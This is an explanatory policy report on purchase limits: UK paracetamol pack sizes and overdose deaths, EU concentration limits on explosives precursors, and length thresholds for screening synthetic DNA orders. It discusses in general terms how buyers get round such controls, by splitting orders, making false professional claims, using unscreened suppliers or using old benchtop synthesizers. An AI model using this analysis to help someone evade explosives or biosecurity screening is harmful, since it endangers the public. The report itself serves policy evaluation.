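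Later interviews found similar behaviour. *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research* (Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith, 2013) reports on 60 patients whom an Oxford hospital treated after larger overdoses between 2008 and 2010. Half had taken the overdose within an hour of first thinking of it, and a quarter within 15 minutes. Just over half already had tablets at home, and more than half took every tablet they had.

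Buyers of drug precursors or restricted computer chips usually have a plan and a reason to get round a limit, as did the organised groups that defeated the American caps on pseudoephedrine. The paracetamol rule is a test of whether a limit can work on people who could easily get round it but mostly do not plan to.

### The first results

In a 2004 study, Hawton and colleagues compared data from before and after the rule, using death records for England and Wales, admissions to six liver units in England and Scotland, and records from five English general hospitals. Suicidal deaths from paracetamol and aspirin-type drugs fell by 22% in the first year, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 11% to 32%. The reduction lasted through the next two years. Compared with 1993 to 1998, there were 199 fewer deaths in the three years after the rule,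 118 of them involving paracetamol.

Average yearly admissions to the liver units for paracetamol poisoning fell from 349 to 230, and liver transplants for the same cause fell from 32 to 21.5. In the second and third years, large overdoses of paracetamol were down by 20% (interval 9% to 29%). The number of people coming to hospital after a paracetamol overdose fell by 15% in the first year and then returned to its old level. This is what one would expect if the rule changed how much people took in an overdose but not how many people overdosed.

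The rule did not cover ibuprofen, so a rise in ibuprofen overdoses could indicate that people had switched from paracetamol. Ibuprofen overdoses rose by 27% in the second and third years (interval 11% to 44%), so some people probably did switch. Deaths involving ibuprofen went from 11 in the five years before the rule to 13 in the three years after it, and every one of those deaths also involved another drug. Even if switching caused the whole increase, it added only about two deaths a year, compared with about 66 a year avoided. Ibuprofen packs in ordinary shops are now also limited to 16 tablets, according to a minister's answer republished by Parallel Parliament.

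### Eleven years of data

In *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013) used an interrupted time series to allow for earlier trends. They had data on deaths in England and Wales for 23 quarters before the rule and 45 after it. They counted deaths from paracetamol alone, with or without alcohol, where the coroner had recorded suicide or an open verdict, meaning the evidence did not settle what the person intended.

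The headline figure combines the sudden drop when the rule began (β₂) with the later change in slope (β₃). The average effect per quarter is

β₂ + β₃m

where m is the time from the start of the rule to the middle of the later period. The results were these:

| Outcome in England and Wales | Average change per quarter | 95% confidence interval | Total over 11¼ years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, suicide or open verdict | −17 | −25 to −9 | 765 fewer |
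| The same, plus accidental deaths | −22 | −30 to −14 | 990 fewer |
| Registrations for a liver transplant | −11 | −20 to −1 | 482 fewer |
| Liver transplants carried out | −3 | −12 to 6 | no significant change |

The 17 fewer deaths per quarter are a 43% reduction. The total of 765 deaths avoided is an imprecise estimate, since multiplying the ends of the interval by 45 quarters gives a range of roughly 400 to 1,100.

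The estimate also assumes that deaths would have kept rising for 11 years at the rate of the five or six years before the rule. To check this, Hawton and colleagues made a more cautious calculation, in which deaths would have stayed at their 1998 level, and found a 35% reduction. The University of Oxford puts the most conservative estimate, which also allows for other influences, at 40 lives saved a year instead of 68.

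The liver results are weaker. Registrations for a transplant fell by 61%, but the fall was not significant under the cautious calculation, and the fall in actual transplants was not significant under either calculation. The 2004 study had found a clearer drop in transplants, but it did not account for earlier trends. Some later papers have misreported the 2013 result. *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses*, a study of Scottish hospital data, reports that the rule cut both deaths and liver transplants by 61%, but that figure applies only to registrations.

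### Did the rule cause the fall?

One objection is that the death rate from paracetamol began to fall before the rule took effect in September 1998. According to Morgan and colleagues, it peaked in 1997, at 8.8 per million people. Manufacturers had begun changing their packs in January 1998, which could account for part of an early decline. When Hawton and colleagues reran their analysis with January 1998 as the starting date, they still found a significant reduction over the whole period, but the sudden drop disappeared. A gradual change of packs might well produce a gradual decline, so this does not refute the rule's effect. It does weaken the argument, because the sudden drop in September 1998 is the best evidence against other explanations, and that drop depends on the chosen starting date.

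Morgan and colleagues raised the more serious objection that deaths from other drugs also fell. They divided the death rate for each of several comparison groups by the rate for paracetamol and tested whether the ratio changed after 1998. If the rule had a specific effect, paracetamol deaths should have fallen more than the others and the ratio should have risen. The ratios for aspirin and antidepressants did not change significantly. They concluded that there was little evidence that paracetamol deaths fell more than deaths from other drugs or suicides by other means.

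Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, replied that aspirin was a poor comparison because the same rule applied to it, so a similar fall in aspirin deaths counts in the rule's favour if anything. They attributed the fall in antidepressant deaths to doctors prescribing newer drugs that are less dangerous in an overdose. They also pointed out that failing to find a statistically significant difference does not show that there was none. (David Gunnell later worked on the 2013 study.)

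Morgan and colleagues' results support the rule more than their conclusion does. The ratio rose significantly for two of the four groups: suicide by means other than drugs, and medicines that combine paracetamol with another drug. The authors treated these combination medicines as outside the rule, but deaths in this group then fell faster in later years. With aspirin set aside, only antidepressants are left as evidence against a specific effect, and there is a plausible separate reason for the decline in antidepressant deaths.

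The 2013 study adjusted for the same problem by adding deaths from other drugs to the regression, and the estimate for paracetamol hardly changed. A rougher comparison gives a smaller effect. Deaths from other drugs were 25% below their projected level, and paracetamol deaths were 43% below theirs. If paracetamol deaths would have fallen by 25% anyway, the rule accounts for a further drop of about 24% (0.57 ÷ 0.75 = 0.76), or some 320 deaths over the period instead of 765. The regression probably removes less because it relies on how closely the two series moved together from quarter to quarter, so it can miss a slow decline common to both. On this evidence, the rule very likely saved lives, but the number could easily be half the published estimate.

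Buckley and Gunnell acknowledge that two studies in Scotland, which had the same rule, found no change. Scotland has about a tenth of the population of England and Wales, so a proportional effect would be around seven fewer deaths a year, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. This may explain the result, but nobody has shown that it does.

Hospitals also got better over these years at early care, including use of the antidote, and at keeping patients with liver failure alive. Hawton and colleagues replied that such progress is continuous and could not cause a sudden drop. This is a fair answer for 1998 but a weaker one for the later years, when the gap between actual and projected deaths kept widening. Transplant registrations, however, should have risen after doctors relaxed the criteria for registering a patient in 2005.

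Regulators also withdrew some other painkillers during the period, including co-proxamol, a prescription medicine containing paracetamol, which went off the market in 2007. The study left out deaths involving co-proxamol, so its withdrawal cannot explain the result directly. The study could not measure how many people turned to other methods, but suicides overall fell during the period, so there is no sign that such a shift cancelled out the gain.

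*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, a 2025 overview of systematic reviews, describes a similar division in the wider literature. The early studies, most of which covered only a year or two, disagreed about how smaller packs affected deaths, while later studies linked them to fewer deaths.

### Shops that sold more

Buckley and Gunnell thought the effect was smaller than regulators had hoped because shops did not apply the rules properly. They cite a London study from three years after the rule began, in which 46% of people who came to hospital after an overdose had bought paracetamol in a way that broke the spirit of the law and the voluntary limits.

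Compliance seems to have improved by the time of the Oxford interviews. Ten of the 60 patients had tried to buy more than 32 tablets in one purchase, and four succeeded. Nine said they knew of the limit and had bought their tablets in separate purchases. Since the interviewers recruited only people who had taken larger overdoses, the limit probably fails less often than it did in this group. Nearly all the patients (52 of 58) said they would still have taken an overdose if packs had been smaller. This is weak evidence against the rule, because its purpose was to reduce the amount at hand.

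Most large British retailers now limit each customer to two packs under voluntary guidance, which online sellers do not always follow. In *Marketplace sellers breaking the law on the sale of painkillers*, an investigation for the consumer group Which?, Walsh placed orders for painkillers above the legal maximum with eight online sellers, and most sent the full amount.

Paracetamol taken alone still killed an average of 121 people a year in England and Wales between 2000 and 2009, including accidental deaths. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* estimates that hospitals in England see about 50,000 overdoses of paracetamol alone each year. In September 2024 the Commission on Human Medicines, which advises the government, recommended both education and legislation to deal with excessive sales, according to a health minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Ahmed 2026, *Paracetamol*).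 *MHRA is ‘exploring legislative actions’ to restrict paracetamol sales, says health minister*, in The Pharmaceutical Journal, reports that the medicines regulator has since updated its voluntary guidance and is exploring legislation.

### Smaller packs in Ireland and Australia

If smaller packs help, stricter limits might help more. Ireland went further than Britain in October 2001, allowing at most 24 tablets per pack in pharmacies and 12 elsewhere, and only one pack per transaction. Calls to the country's poisons centre suggested that overdoses became smaller in the first two years, according to *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol in the United Kingdom*.

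A direct comparison with England was less encouraging, because the typical overdose was about the same size in both countries. Gunnell and colleagues compared 4,858 paracetamol overdoses at six English hospitals with 3,509 at hospitals across Ireland between 2002 and 2007. The Irish patients had taken the equivalent of about 27% more ordinary shop packs on average, which made up for most of the difference in pack size.

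In both countries the amounts taken clustered at whole numbers of packs, so pack size clearly had some influence on what people took. The researchers had no sales figures and could not tell whether Irish shops were ignoring the one-pack rule or Irish households were keeping more packs at home. People in Ireland who took small overdoses may also have been less likely to go to hospital, which would make the Irish average look larger than it was. The study suggests that reducing packs from 16 tablets to 12 gains little by itself, but it cannot show what would have happened in Ireland with larger packs.

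Australia's new supermarket limit, in force since February 2025, is the same as Britain's. About 50 Australians die from paracetamol overdoses each year and about 225 go to hospital with liver injury, according to the TGA. If the average cupboard holds half a pack, the supermarket change reduces its contents from 10 tablets to 8, while the pharmacy change reduces them from 50 to 25. Most of any benefit should therefore come from the pharmacy change, although pharmacy packs are still larger than British ones. Pharmacists can sell packs of up to 100 under supervision.

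Both kinds of pack must now also use blister packaging. The PSA, the Australian pharmacists' professional body, argues in *Changes to paracetamol scheduling will reduce risk of harm* that having to press out each tablet slows a person down during an impulsive act. American law also requires blister packs for pseudoephedrine, but a short delay matters more to a person who may change their mind within minutes.

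Australia's smaller packs are too recent to evaluate fully, according to Chidiac, Buckley and colleagues (2026) in *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*. Their data, on 19,895 people admitted to hospital in New South Wales, end in September 2020, before the new packs were introduced. More than a fifth of those who had poisoned themselves intentionally were admitted again for the same reason, most often within a year. The researchers expect smaller packs to make overdoses less severe but doubt that the packs will prevent repeated overdoses, which they attribute to mental illness and substance use. They call for better care after a first overdose.

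## Concentration limits on explosives precursors in the European Union

The European Union (EU) limits the concentration of explosives precursors, which are chemicals that people can misuse to make bombs. Paracetamol limits instead reduce the number of tablets in a pack. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), which accompanied the proposal for the current law, mentions disinfectants, shampoos, carpet cleaners and printer ink among the products that contain these chemicals at low concentrations. Industry uses higher concentrations to treat metal surfaces and produce medicines.

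Terrorists used homemade explosives in Madrid in 2004, London in 2005, Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017. The EU's first common rules on explosives precursors, Regulation 98/2013, applied from September 2014. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* replaced them on 1 February 2021.

### Why the limit is on strength

When deciding how to control a precursor, the European Union considers how great a threat it poses, how large the trade in it is, and whether there is a concentration at which it still works for its ordinary uses but is much less likely to be used in a bomb. Where such a concentration exists, most customers can still buy a product that works.

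Splitting purchases, the usual way around a quantity limit, does not defeat a concentration limit, because buying a weak product in ten shops does not make it stronger. Shops can also apply the limit by reading the label. However, the limit works only if the weak product is hard to misuse. Lawmakers allowed for mistakes about this by letting the Commission change a limit after research and testing, and by letting a member country set a lower one if it has reasonable grounds to believe that people could misuse the chemical at the permitted strength.

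Hydrogen peroxide, a common bleach and disinfectant, is one of nine restricted precursors. According to the European Commission, it was also a starting material for the homemade explosives that attackers in the EU most commonly used. The rules for it depend on its concentration by weight:

| Concentration | Members of the public | Professional users |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12% | May buy it freely | May buy it freely |
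| Above 12% and up to 35% | Need a licence, in countries that issue them | May buy it after checks by the seller |
| Above 35% | May not buy or possess it | May buy it after checks by the seller |

Members of the public need a licence for hydrogen peroxide above 12% in countries that issue licences for it, and may not have it above that concentration in countries that do not. The Regulation does not limit the amount at any concentration.

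A further nine precursors are only reportable. Anyone may buy them, but sellers must report suspicious purchases.

### Licences and professional buyers

Each country decides whether to issue licences, and the Regulation allows them for only four of the nine restricted precursors. It allows none for ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser ingredient, or for four chlorates and perchlorates, for which lawmakers saw no legitimate private use. Lawmakers also set a maximum concentration for each precursor that can be licensed, because they judged that the risk above it outweighs the few legitimate private uses. For one precursor the maximum is 100%, so a licence can cover any concentration.

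Before issuing a licence, officials must consider why the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker or different product would do, how the applicant will store it, and whether they have a criminal record anywhere in the EU. A licence lasts three years at most. At each sale, the seller checks the licence and the buyer's identity and records the amount on the licence, where later sellers can see it. This lets sellers track a buyer's combined purchases to some extent without a shared database like the one that tracks pseudoephedrine in the United States.

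Professional users need no licence and face no concentration limit, but sellers must carry out know-your-customer checks. The seller asks for proof of identity, the company's details and the intended use, and judges whether that use fits the business. One check is enough for a year unless a later purchase differs significantly from earlier ones. Sellers must keep the information for 18 months.

The definition of a professional user includes part-time farmers, regardless of how much land they have. This exempts small farms from the limits, but sellers cannot rely on the size of a business to recognise a false claim. The European Commission reported that some attackers had obtained precursors by falsely claiming professional use under the 2013 rules, which did not clearly define "professional user".

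### Reports of suspicious purchases

The duty to report covers all 18 precursors at almost any concentration, including hydrogen peroxide weak enough to be sold freely. It exempts only uniform mixtures of more than five ingredients in which each listed precursor makes up less than 1%. Sellers must report a purchase or attempted purchase within 24 hours of judging it suspicious. Warning signs include a customer who cannot explain the intended use, refuses to show identification, insists on paying a large sum in cash, or wants an unusual quantity, combination or concentration.

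Quantity therefore still matters, but sellers must judge how much is suspicious. Unlike the American rule on cash transactions, the EU rules set no fixed amount, so a buyer cannot know exactly how much will attract notice. But the system depends on shop assistants knowing which products contain precursors and what ordinary customers buy.

A seller may refuse a suspicious purchase, but must report it whether or not the sale goes ahead. Sellers, professional users and licence holders must also report significant thefts and disappearances within 24 hours of discovering them. Every country must run a contact point that takes reports day and night.

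Online marketplaces have lighter duties than sellers. They need not check a buyer's identity or licence, which is the seller's job. They must inform sellers of the rules, help them comply (for instance, with tools for verifying licences), and detect and report suspicious transactions. The European Union does not require them to monitor everything on their sites, and a marketplace with reasonable detection procedures is not liable for a transaction it misses.

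### Problems with the 2013 rules

Regulation 98/2013 already banned public access to certain precursors above set concentrations, but it let countries use licensing or registration instead. Under registration, a customer only had to show identification and have the seller record the purchase. By 2018, twelve of the 28 member countries banned all the restricted precursors, eight licensed them all, and eight combined different systems. Among the countries that issued licences, some granted them by default and others only when they had a reason to.

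Registration failed because attackers, especially those who expected to die, did not mind giving their names. The European Commission mentions many reported cases in which investigators discovered after an attack that the terrorists had registered purchases in several places under their real names. A record can deter someone who fears later arrest, but police can use it to stop a suicide attacker only if they notice the pattern of purchases in time, and they often did not receive the lists promptly.

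The 2019 Regulation ended the registration option and set minimum criteria for licences. According to EUbusiness, it also restricted two more chemicals, sulphuric acid and ammonium nitrate. Sulphuric acid had previously been only reportable.

Many sellers did not know about the rules. The European Commission cites market research from one country showing that a considerable number of retailers did not realise they sold precursors. Retailers often expected manufacturers to identify and label the products, while manufacturers thought the labelling rules did not concern them because they did not sell to the public. Some countries rarely inspected shops. The 2019 Regulation therefore requires suppliers to pass information down the supply chain, sellers to instruct their staff, and governments to run awareness campaigns every year and to give inspectors adequate resources.

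Attackers also adapted to the controls. Some bought precursors at different times and in different quantities and strengths to avoid notice. In one attack, the perpetrators ordered reportable chemicals online from different addresses. Such splitting was possible because a limit on strength does not restrict quantity, and the duty to report depends on someone seeing enough of the purchases to become suspicious.

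Some differences between countries remain because the new Regulation permits them. The country list in the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) describes a ban in 16 of the 27 member countries and some form of licensing in eight. It does not specify the system in the other three. Portugal licenses one precursor and Sweden four.

Other differences come from slow implementation. In November 2025, almost five years after the Regulation took effect, Bulgaria, Czechia, Poland and Romania were still preparing new national legislation. A Bulgarian government bill, either in preparation then or approved since, would drop a national requirement for special labels on precursors, according to Novinata.bg's *Затягат контрола върху вещества за производство на експлозиви заради заплахата от тероризъм*. The government is concerned that labels would draw attention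 to products that people could misuse. But without labels, shop staff need some other way to recognise those products.

### Measuring the effect

Nobody can estimate the effect of these rules in the way that researchers estimated the effect of smaller paracetamol packs, because bombings are too rare. Suppose a group of countries had four such attacks a year and a new rule prevented one of them. After n years under the rule, the expected total would be n attacks lower than in the n years before it. If attacks occur independently, the standard error of that difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

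√(4n + 3n) = √(7n)

The expected fall reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance when n is at least 1.96 × √(7n), or about 27 years of data on each side. If one network carries out several attacks, the counts vary more and even more years of data are needed.

The yearly figures are erratic. The European Commission cites estimates that attacks with explosives cost the EU €779 million in 2015 and €586 million in 2016, far more than in the preceding years, because so many people died in those two years. The number of attacks with explosives had fallen from the late 1990s until 2012 and then rose, so the first Regulation took effect during an increase. A rise or fall in attacks does not prove whether the rules worked. Comparisons between countries are not much more reliable, since an attacker can buy chemicals in one country and use them in another.

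Reports of suspicious purchases are more numerous, and countries must send the Commission yearly totals. The total depends on three things:

reports = a × d + f

Here a is the number of attempted purchases by would-be bomb-makers, d is the share of them that sellers report, and f is the number of reports about innocent customers. With 20 attempts, a detection rate of 10% and 98 false alarms, there are 100 reports. If training doubles both the detection rate and the false alarms, there are 200 reports, although the threat has not changed. If the number of attempts then halves, the total falls only to 198. A rising count may therefore be a sign that sellers are more aware, but it is almost no guide to the number of plots. The share of reports that lead to an arrest or a seizure would be more informative, but the Regulation does not include it in the figures that countries must provide each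 year.

Seizures are also ambiguous, because when police find a large stock of precursors, detection has worked but someone has already managed to acquire the stock. Some countries told the European Commission that police cases involving precursors fell significantly after the first Regulation took effect. As with counts of methamphetamine laboratories, the fall could reflect less misuse or less detection.

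Individual cases are more useful because investigators can trace what happened. In 2015 a German shop's report of a suspicious purchase helped police prevent a planned attack on a cycling race in Frankfurt. This is good evidence that reporting can work, but not that concentration limits do. In several other investigations, terrorists had obtained regulated precursors legally, or at least without theft. Those cases prove that the first Regulation left serious gaps, but they do not show how many other people gave up, settled for a less effective weapon, or took longer and were caught.

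There is reasonable evidence that the limits made strong products scarcer. Some sellers withdrew them, and in some countries even customers who could apply for a licence struggled to find them. Scarcity is a necessary step towards preventing attacks, but it also burdens hobbyists and other honest users. The Commission used its account to support its own proposal and left out details of attacks for security reasons, so outsiders cannot check some of its claims.

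### Adding chemicals as misuse shifts

A list of controlled chemicals gives attackers a reason to look for unlisted ones. The Commission can respond with a delegated act that makes another chemical reportable or changes the concentration limit of one already restricted. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, normally within two months. In an emergency, it can apply at once. But adding a chemical to the restricted list requires a new EU law, which takes much longer.

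An EU country can restrict a chemical on its own territory before the EU acts if it has reasonable grounds to suspect misuse. It must tell the Commission, which then considers an EU-wide change and can order the country to withdraw an unjustified measure. This is faster than waiting for an EU-wide change, but buyers may be able to get the chemical across the border until other countries restrict it too.

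The Commission has rarely used its own power to change the lists. It made three chemicals reportable in 2016, under the old Regulation. Its report on the new Regulation, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2023)710* (2023), records no additions and no changed limits between July 2019 and October 2023. Its expert group considered some new substances but never thought a change necessary. Over the same period, the EU police agency Europol observed that the most common type of homemade explosive was becoming less common while others were increasing. Several of the chemicals involved were already on the lists, which may be why the Commission did not change them. The report does not give reasons for individual substances, so it is hard to tell whether the Commission was right to make no changes or was slow to act.

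Controls on drug precursors have had to change faster than those on explosives precursors. The European Commission says that criminal networks increasingly use "designer precursors", chemicals with no known legitimate use outside research and innovation. After the EU's drugs agency completed its first assessments of precursors in 2025, the Commission extended controls to nine more chemicals from 18 September 2026, according to EUDA (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* reports that two committees of the European Parliament have also backed a ban on designer precursors, with exceptions for legitimate research. Such a broad ban has little effect on the public, but a similar ban on explosives precursors would be much more disruptive because many of them are household or farm products.

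The European Commission had to evaluate the explosives Regulation by 2 February 2026. It began collecting views on a revision in July 2024 and held a public consultation from March to June 2025. The consultation's subjects included the threat from "alternative explosives precursors" and ways of controlling them, according to the Commission's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*. The Commission said in a counter-terrorism agenda of 26 February 2026 that it was still reviewing the Regulation. Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian page that tracks the revision, lists it as in preparation. The revision's stated aims are to fix the shortcomings that the evaluation identifies and possibly to cover other high-risk chemicals that could be used in attacks.

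## Length thresholds for screening synthetic DNA orders

Laboratories buy much of their DNA from companies that make it to order. A customer sends a text file with the desired sequence of nucleotides, the four kinds of chemical unit that make up DNA, and the company builds and ships the molecule. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (Cerles, Dingus-Simmons and Casagrande, 2026) describes two main products in this market. Synthetic genes are long, double-stranded pieces that researchers use to study proteins or engineer microbes. Oligonucleotides are short single strands used in standard laboratory techniques. One company, Integrated DNA Technologies, ships about 90,000 oligonucleotides a day.

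Many DNA synthesis companies screen their customers' orders because some sequences come from pathogens or toxins. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, describes the usual steps in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a "sequence of concern", staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A match proves little by itself, because vaccine researchers need some of the same sequences that an attacker would.

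Screening rules usually set a minimum length, below which a company may sell DNA without checking it against databases of dangerous sequences. The company must screen longer orders but may still fill them, just as American rules require large cash transactions to be reported but don't prohibit them. The same length is often the shortest stretch of a longer sequence that can count as a match.

Splitting an order into shorter pieces can defeat a length threshold, though not a concentration limit, because laboratories routinely join short pieces of DNA into long ones. The threshold therefore protects only to the extent that the pieces are hard to join or someone notices that they belong together.

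### From 200 nucleotides to 50

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) traces US policy to 2006, when a federal advisory board recommended focusing on the point where a digital sequence becomes physical DNA. That same year, a supplier sold a fragment of a dangerous pathogen's DNA without adequate vetting. Companies began screening voluntarily in the late 2000s and formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which set common standards. The US health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and expanded it in 2023.

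In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a framework requiring researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened orders. The office planned to lower the length threshold for screening in two stages.

| American rule | Shortest sequence covered | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | 200 base pairs, double-stranded only | Voluntary |
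| 2024 framework, planned from 26 April 2025 | 200 nucleotides | Condition of federal funding |
| 2024 framework, planned from 13 October 2026 | 50 nucleotides | Condition of federal funding |
| 2026 national policy, in full force from October 2027 | 50 nucleotides | Condition of federal funding, with independent tests and penalties |

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to start, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline by 15 months. In the meantime, nobody could be sure how far the old framework still applied. On 2 October 2026, eleven days before the second stage was due, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised for that stage.

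The replacement came on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that campaigns for mandatory screening, describes the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. They must also report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, compared with two years for American pseudoephedrine logbooks. Researchers can lose federal funding for up to five years for a violation, which can also count against their whole institution.

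The government is phasing in these requirements over 340 days, so in December 2026 the 50-nucleotide threshold is official American policy but does not yet fully bind the researchers it covers. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly, according to a Chinese summary of a report in *Science* (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. Cerles and colleagues cite an estimate that these buyers account for 25% of American research on human pathogens, but the buyers' share of the risk may be larger, since a person planning an attack does not need a federal grant. The policy affects them only if their supplier chooses to screen everyone. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and Gammack complains that companies that skip it can take orders away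 from companies that screen.

### Laws under consideration

Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. The Senate bill, S. 3741, which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require every provider of synthetic genes to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House bill is H.R. 10197. Neither had passed by mid-November 2026, and NTI wants lawmakers to merge them and enact the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. California is considering a state law with similar requirements. Gammack supports the federal bill but warns that differing state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

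The United Kingdom has had guidance on screening sequences and customers since October 2024. It is voluntary, and Mehta and Hopkins point out that it has no enforcement mechanism like the American funding condition. The European Commission proposed a stricter system in December 2025, as part of a wider law on biotechnology. Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU would have to screen. Member countries would audit companies according to risk, and penalties could reach 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027.

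### What a shorter threshold costs

Lowering the threshold leaves less DNA unscreened, but short sequences contain less information. Many organisms share short stretches, so a harmless sequence is more likely to resemble a dangerous one by chance. One specialist told Cerles and colleagues that telling closely related viruses apart can take up to about 100 nucleotides.

Gemler, Flyangolts and colleagues (2026) report in *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid* that lowering the screening threshold from 200 nucleotides to 50 increased the share of sequences flagged by about two percentage points. A single order for a pool of oligonucleotides can contain more than 600,000 sequences, so that increase would mean about 12,000 extra alarms. At their quoted pool price of less than $0.0006 per nucleotide, a 50-nucleotide piece sells for under three cents,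 and no company can afford to have a person review 12,000 products at that price. The estimated $15 for screening an order is much easier to absorb for a gene of 1,000 base pairs, which costs about $230.

Even accurate software produces mostly false alarms when dangerous orders are rare. Suppose a company receives a million sequences, ten of them from people who intend harm. If its software catches 95% of dangerous sequences and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it will flag nine or ten of those ten and about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly one alarm in a thousand is real. If a shorter threshold raises the false-alarm rate to 3%, only about one alarm in three thousand is real. Staff who see that many false alarms may stop looking closely.

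The 95% in this example is close to what the best evidence supports. NIST sent developers of screening tools a set of test sequences without revealing which were dangerous. Every tool detected more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence*. But this baseline test was built on current screening recommendations, and a tool could do well on it and still miss a sequence that someone had deliberately altered.

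Cerles and colleagues, who work for the consultancy Deloitte, interviewed eight specialists and concluded that a threshold of 50 nucleotides is about right. A threshold of 30 would require screening much of the market for primers, the short pieces that laboratories use in routine DNA tests. It would also flag customers whose explanations are hard to verify. The specialists considered it extremely difficult to build long sequences from pieces that short. They disagreed about whether to screen pieces of 30 to 49 nucleotides, and Cerles and colleagues call for regular measurements of how well assembly works at different lengths. Such measurements matter because the case for any threshold depends on assembly from shorter pieces being difficult, and it may become easier as methods improve.

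Judging the whole order may work better than lowering the threshold further. Gemler and colleagues propose measuring how much of a dangerous gene or genome the pieces in an order cover together. A thousand flagged pieces may be for an ordinary study if they all come from one gene, but covering nearly a whole genome suggests that someone wants to build it. Several of Gemler's co-authors work for companies that sell screening tools or synthetic DNA. Their demonstration used published genomes, not the altered sequences that a real order might contain. Some of the specialists in the Deloitte study suggested adding a quantity trigger to the length threshold, so that any pool whose combined length exceeds 1,000 nucleotides would be screened.

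### Orders divided among companies

Assessing a whole order does not help if each company sees only part of it. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, told *Science* that someone planning an attack could split purchases among suppliers and join the pieces afterwards. Each supplier might apply the rule correctly and find nothing suspicious. Screening has the same weakness as the separate pharmacy logbooks that American states replaced with shared tracking of cold medicine.

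A buyer may not need to divide the order, because many companies do not screen at all. Cerles and colleagues cite an estimate that only 15% of providers worldwide check for sequences of concern. The share of orders screened is probably higher, since Mehta and Hopkins found that most major companies were screening by 2024. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, calls for more than 80% of companies to screen by 2030 and for buyers to be unable to tell which companies do not. If 80% of companies screen, a buyer who picks one at random has an 80% chance of facing a check, but a buyer who knows which companies do not screen can avoid checks. This secrecy is hard to combine with certification, since honest researchers need to know which suppliers qualify.

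Adding up orders is harder for DNA than for medicine. A register of cold tablets only has to total the grams sold, but a register of DNA orders would have to compare the sequences customers bought, and an unpublished sequence may be a valuable secret for a drug company.

Cryptography can remove part of this problem. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes a free service based on "multi-party oblivious hashing". Hashing turns a sequence into a fingerprint, which software can compare with the fingerprints of dangerous sequences. Several parties each perform part of the calculation, and none of them learns the sequence. The developers claim that the system is fast and has a negligible false-alarm rate.

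Linking two orders at different companies takes more than checking each one privately. Someone would also have to store the fingerprints and compare them over time, and customers would have to trust whoever held them. Gemler and colleagues suggest that their whole-order analysis could extend across companies when someone suspects that a customer has split an order. A screening firm that served many suppliers would be well placed to do this, and Mehta and Hopkins want the government to help such firms grow, though mainly for other reasons.

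The new American policy already requires screening firms to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, which can then compare suspicious orders from different suppliers. Records of pieces that raise no alarm remain in each supplier's own files. Investigators could search those files later, but only if they had some other reason to look. Sharing information across borders is harder still, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that mistrust between the United States and China discourages it.

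### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. No supplier sees the sequences it makes, so screening must happen either when the machine is sold or each time someone uses it. The 2024 framework covered sales of these machines and, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called on manufacturers to build in screening from October 2026.

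The November 2026 policy goes further by requiring that any machine a federally funded laboratory buys refuse jobs that a NIST-verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This is more like a supplier checking every order than checking a purchaser once. It depends on the machine's controls continuing to work even though the laboratory has physical access to them.

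Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, points out that the rule applies only to new machines, according to 王. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines but does not require it. The rule's effect will therefore grow slowly, as laboratories replace their equipment. Private buyers are a separate gap. *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urged Congress to give regulators clearer authority over synthesis outside federally funded research, including benchtop machines.

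### Why proposals on AI misuse rely on screening

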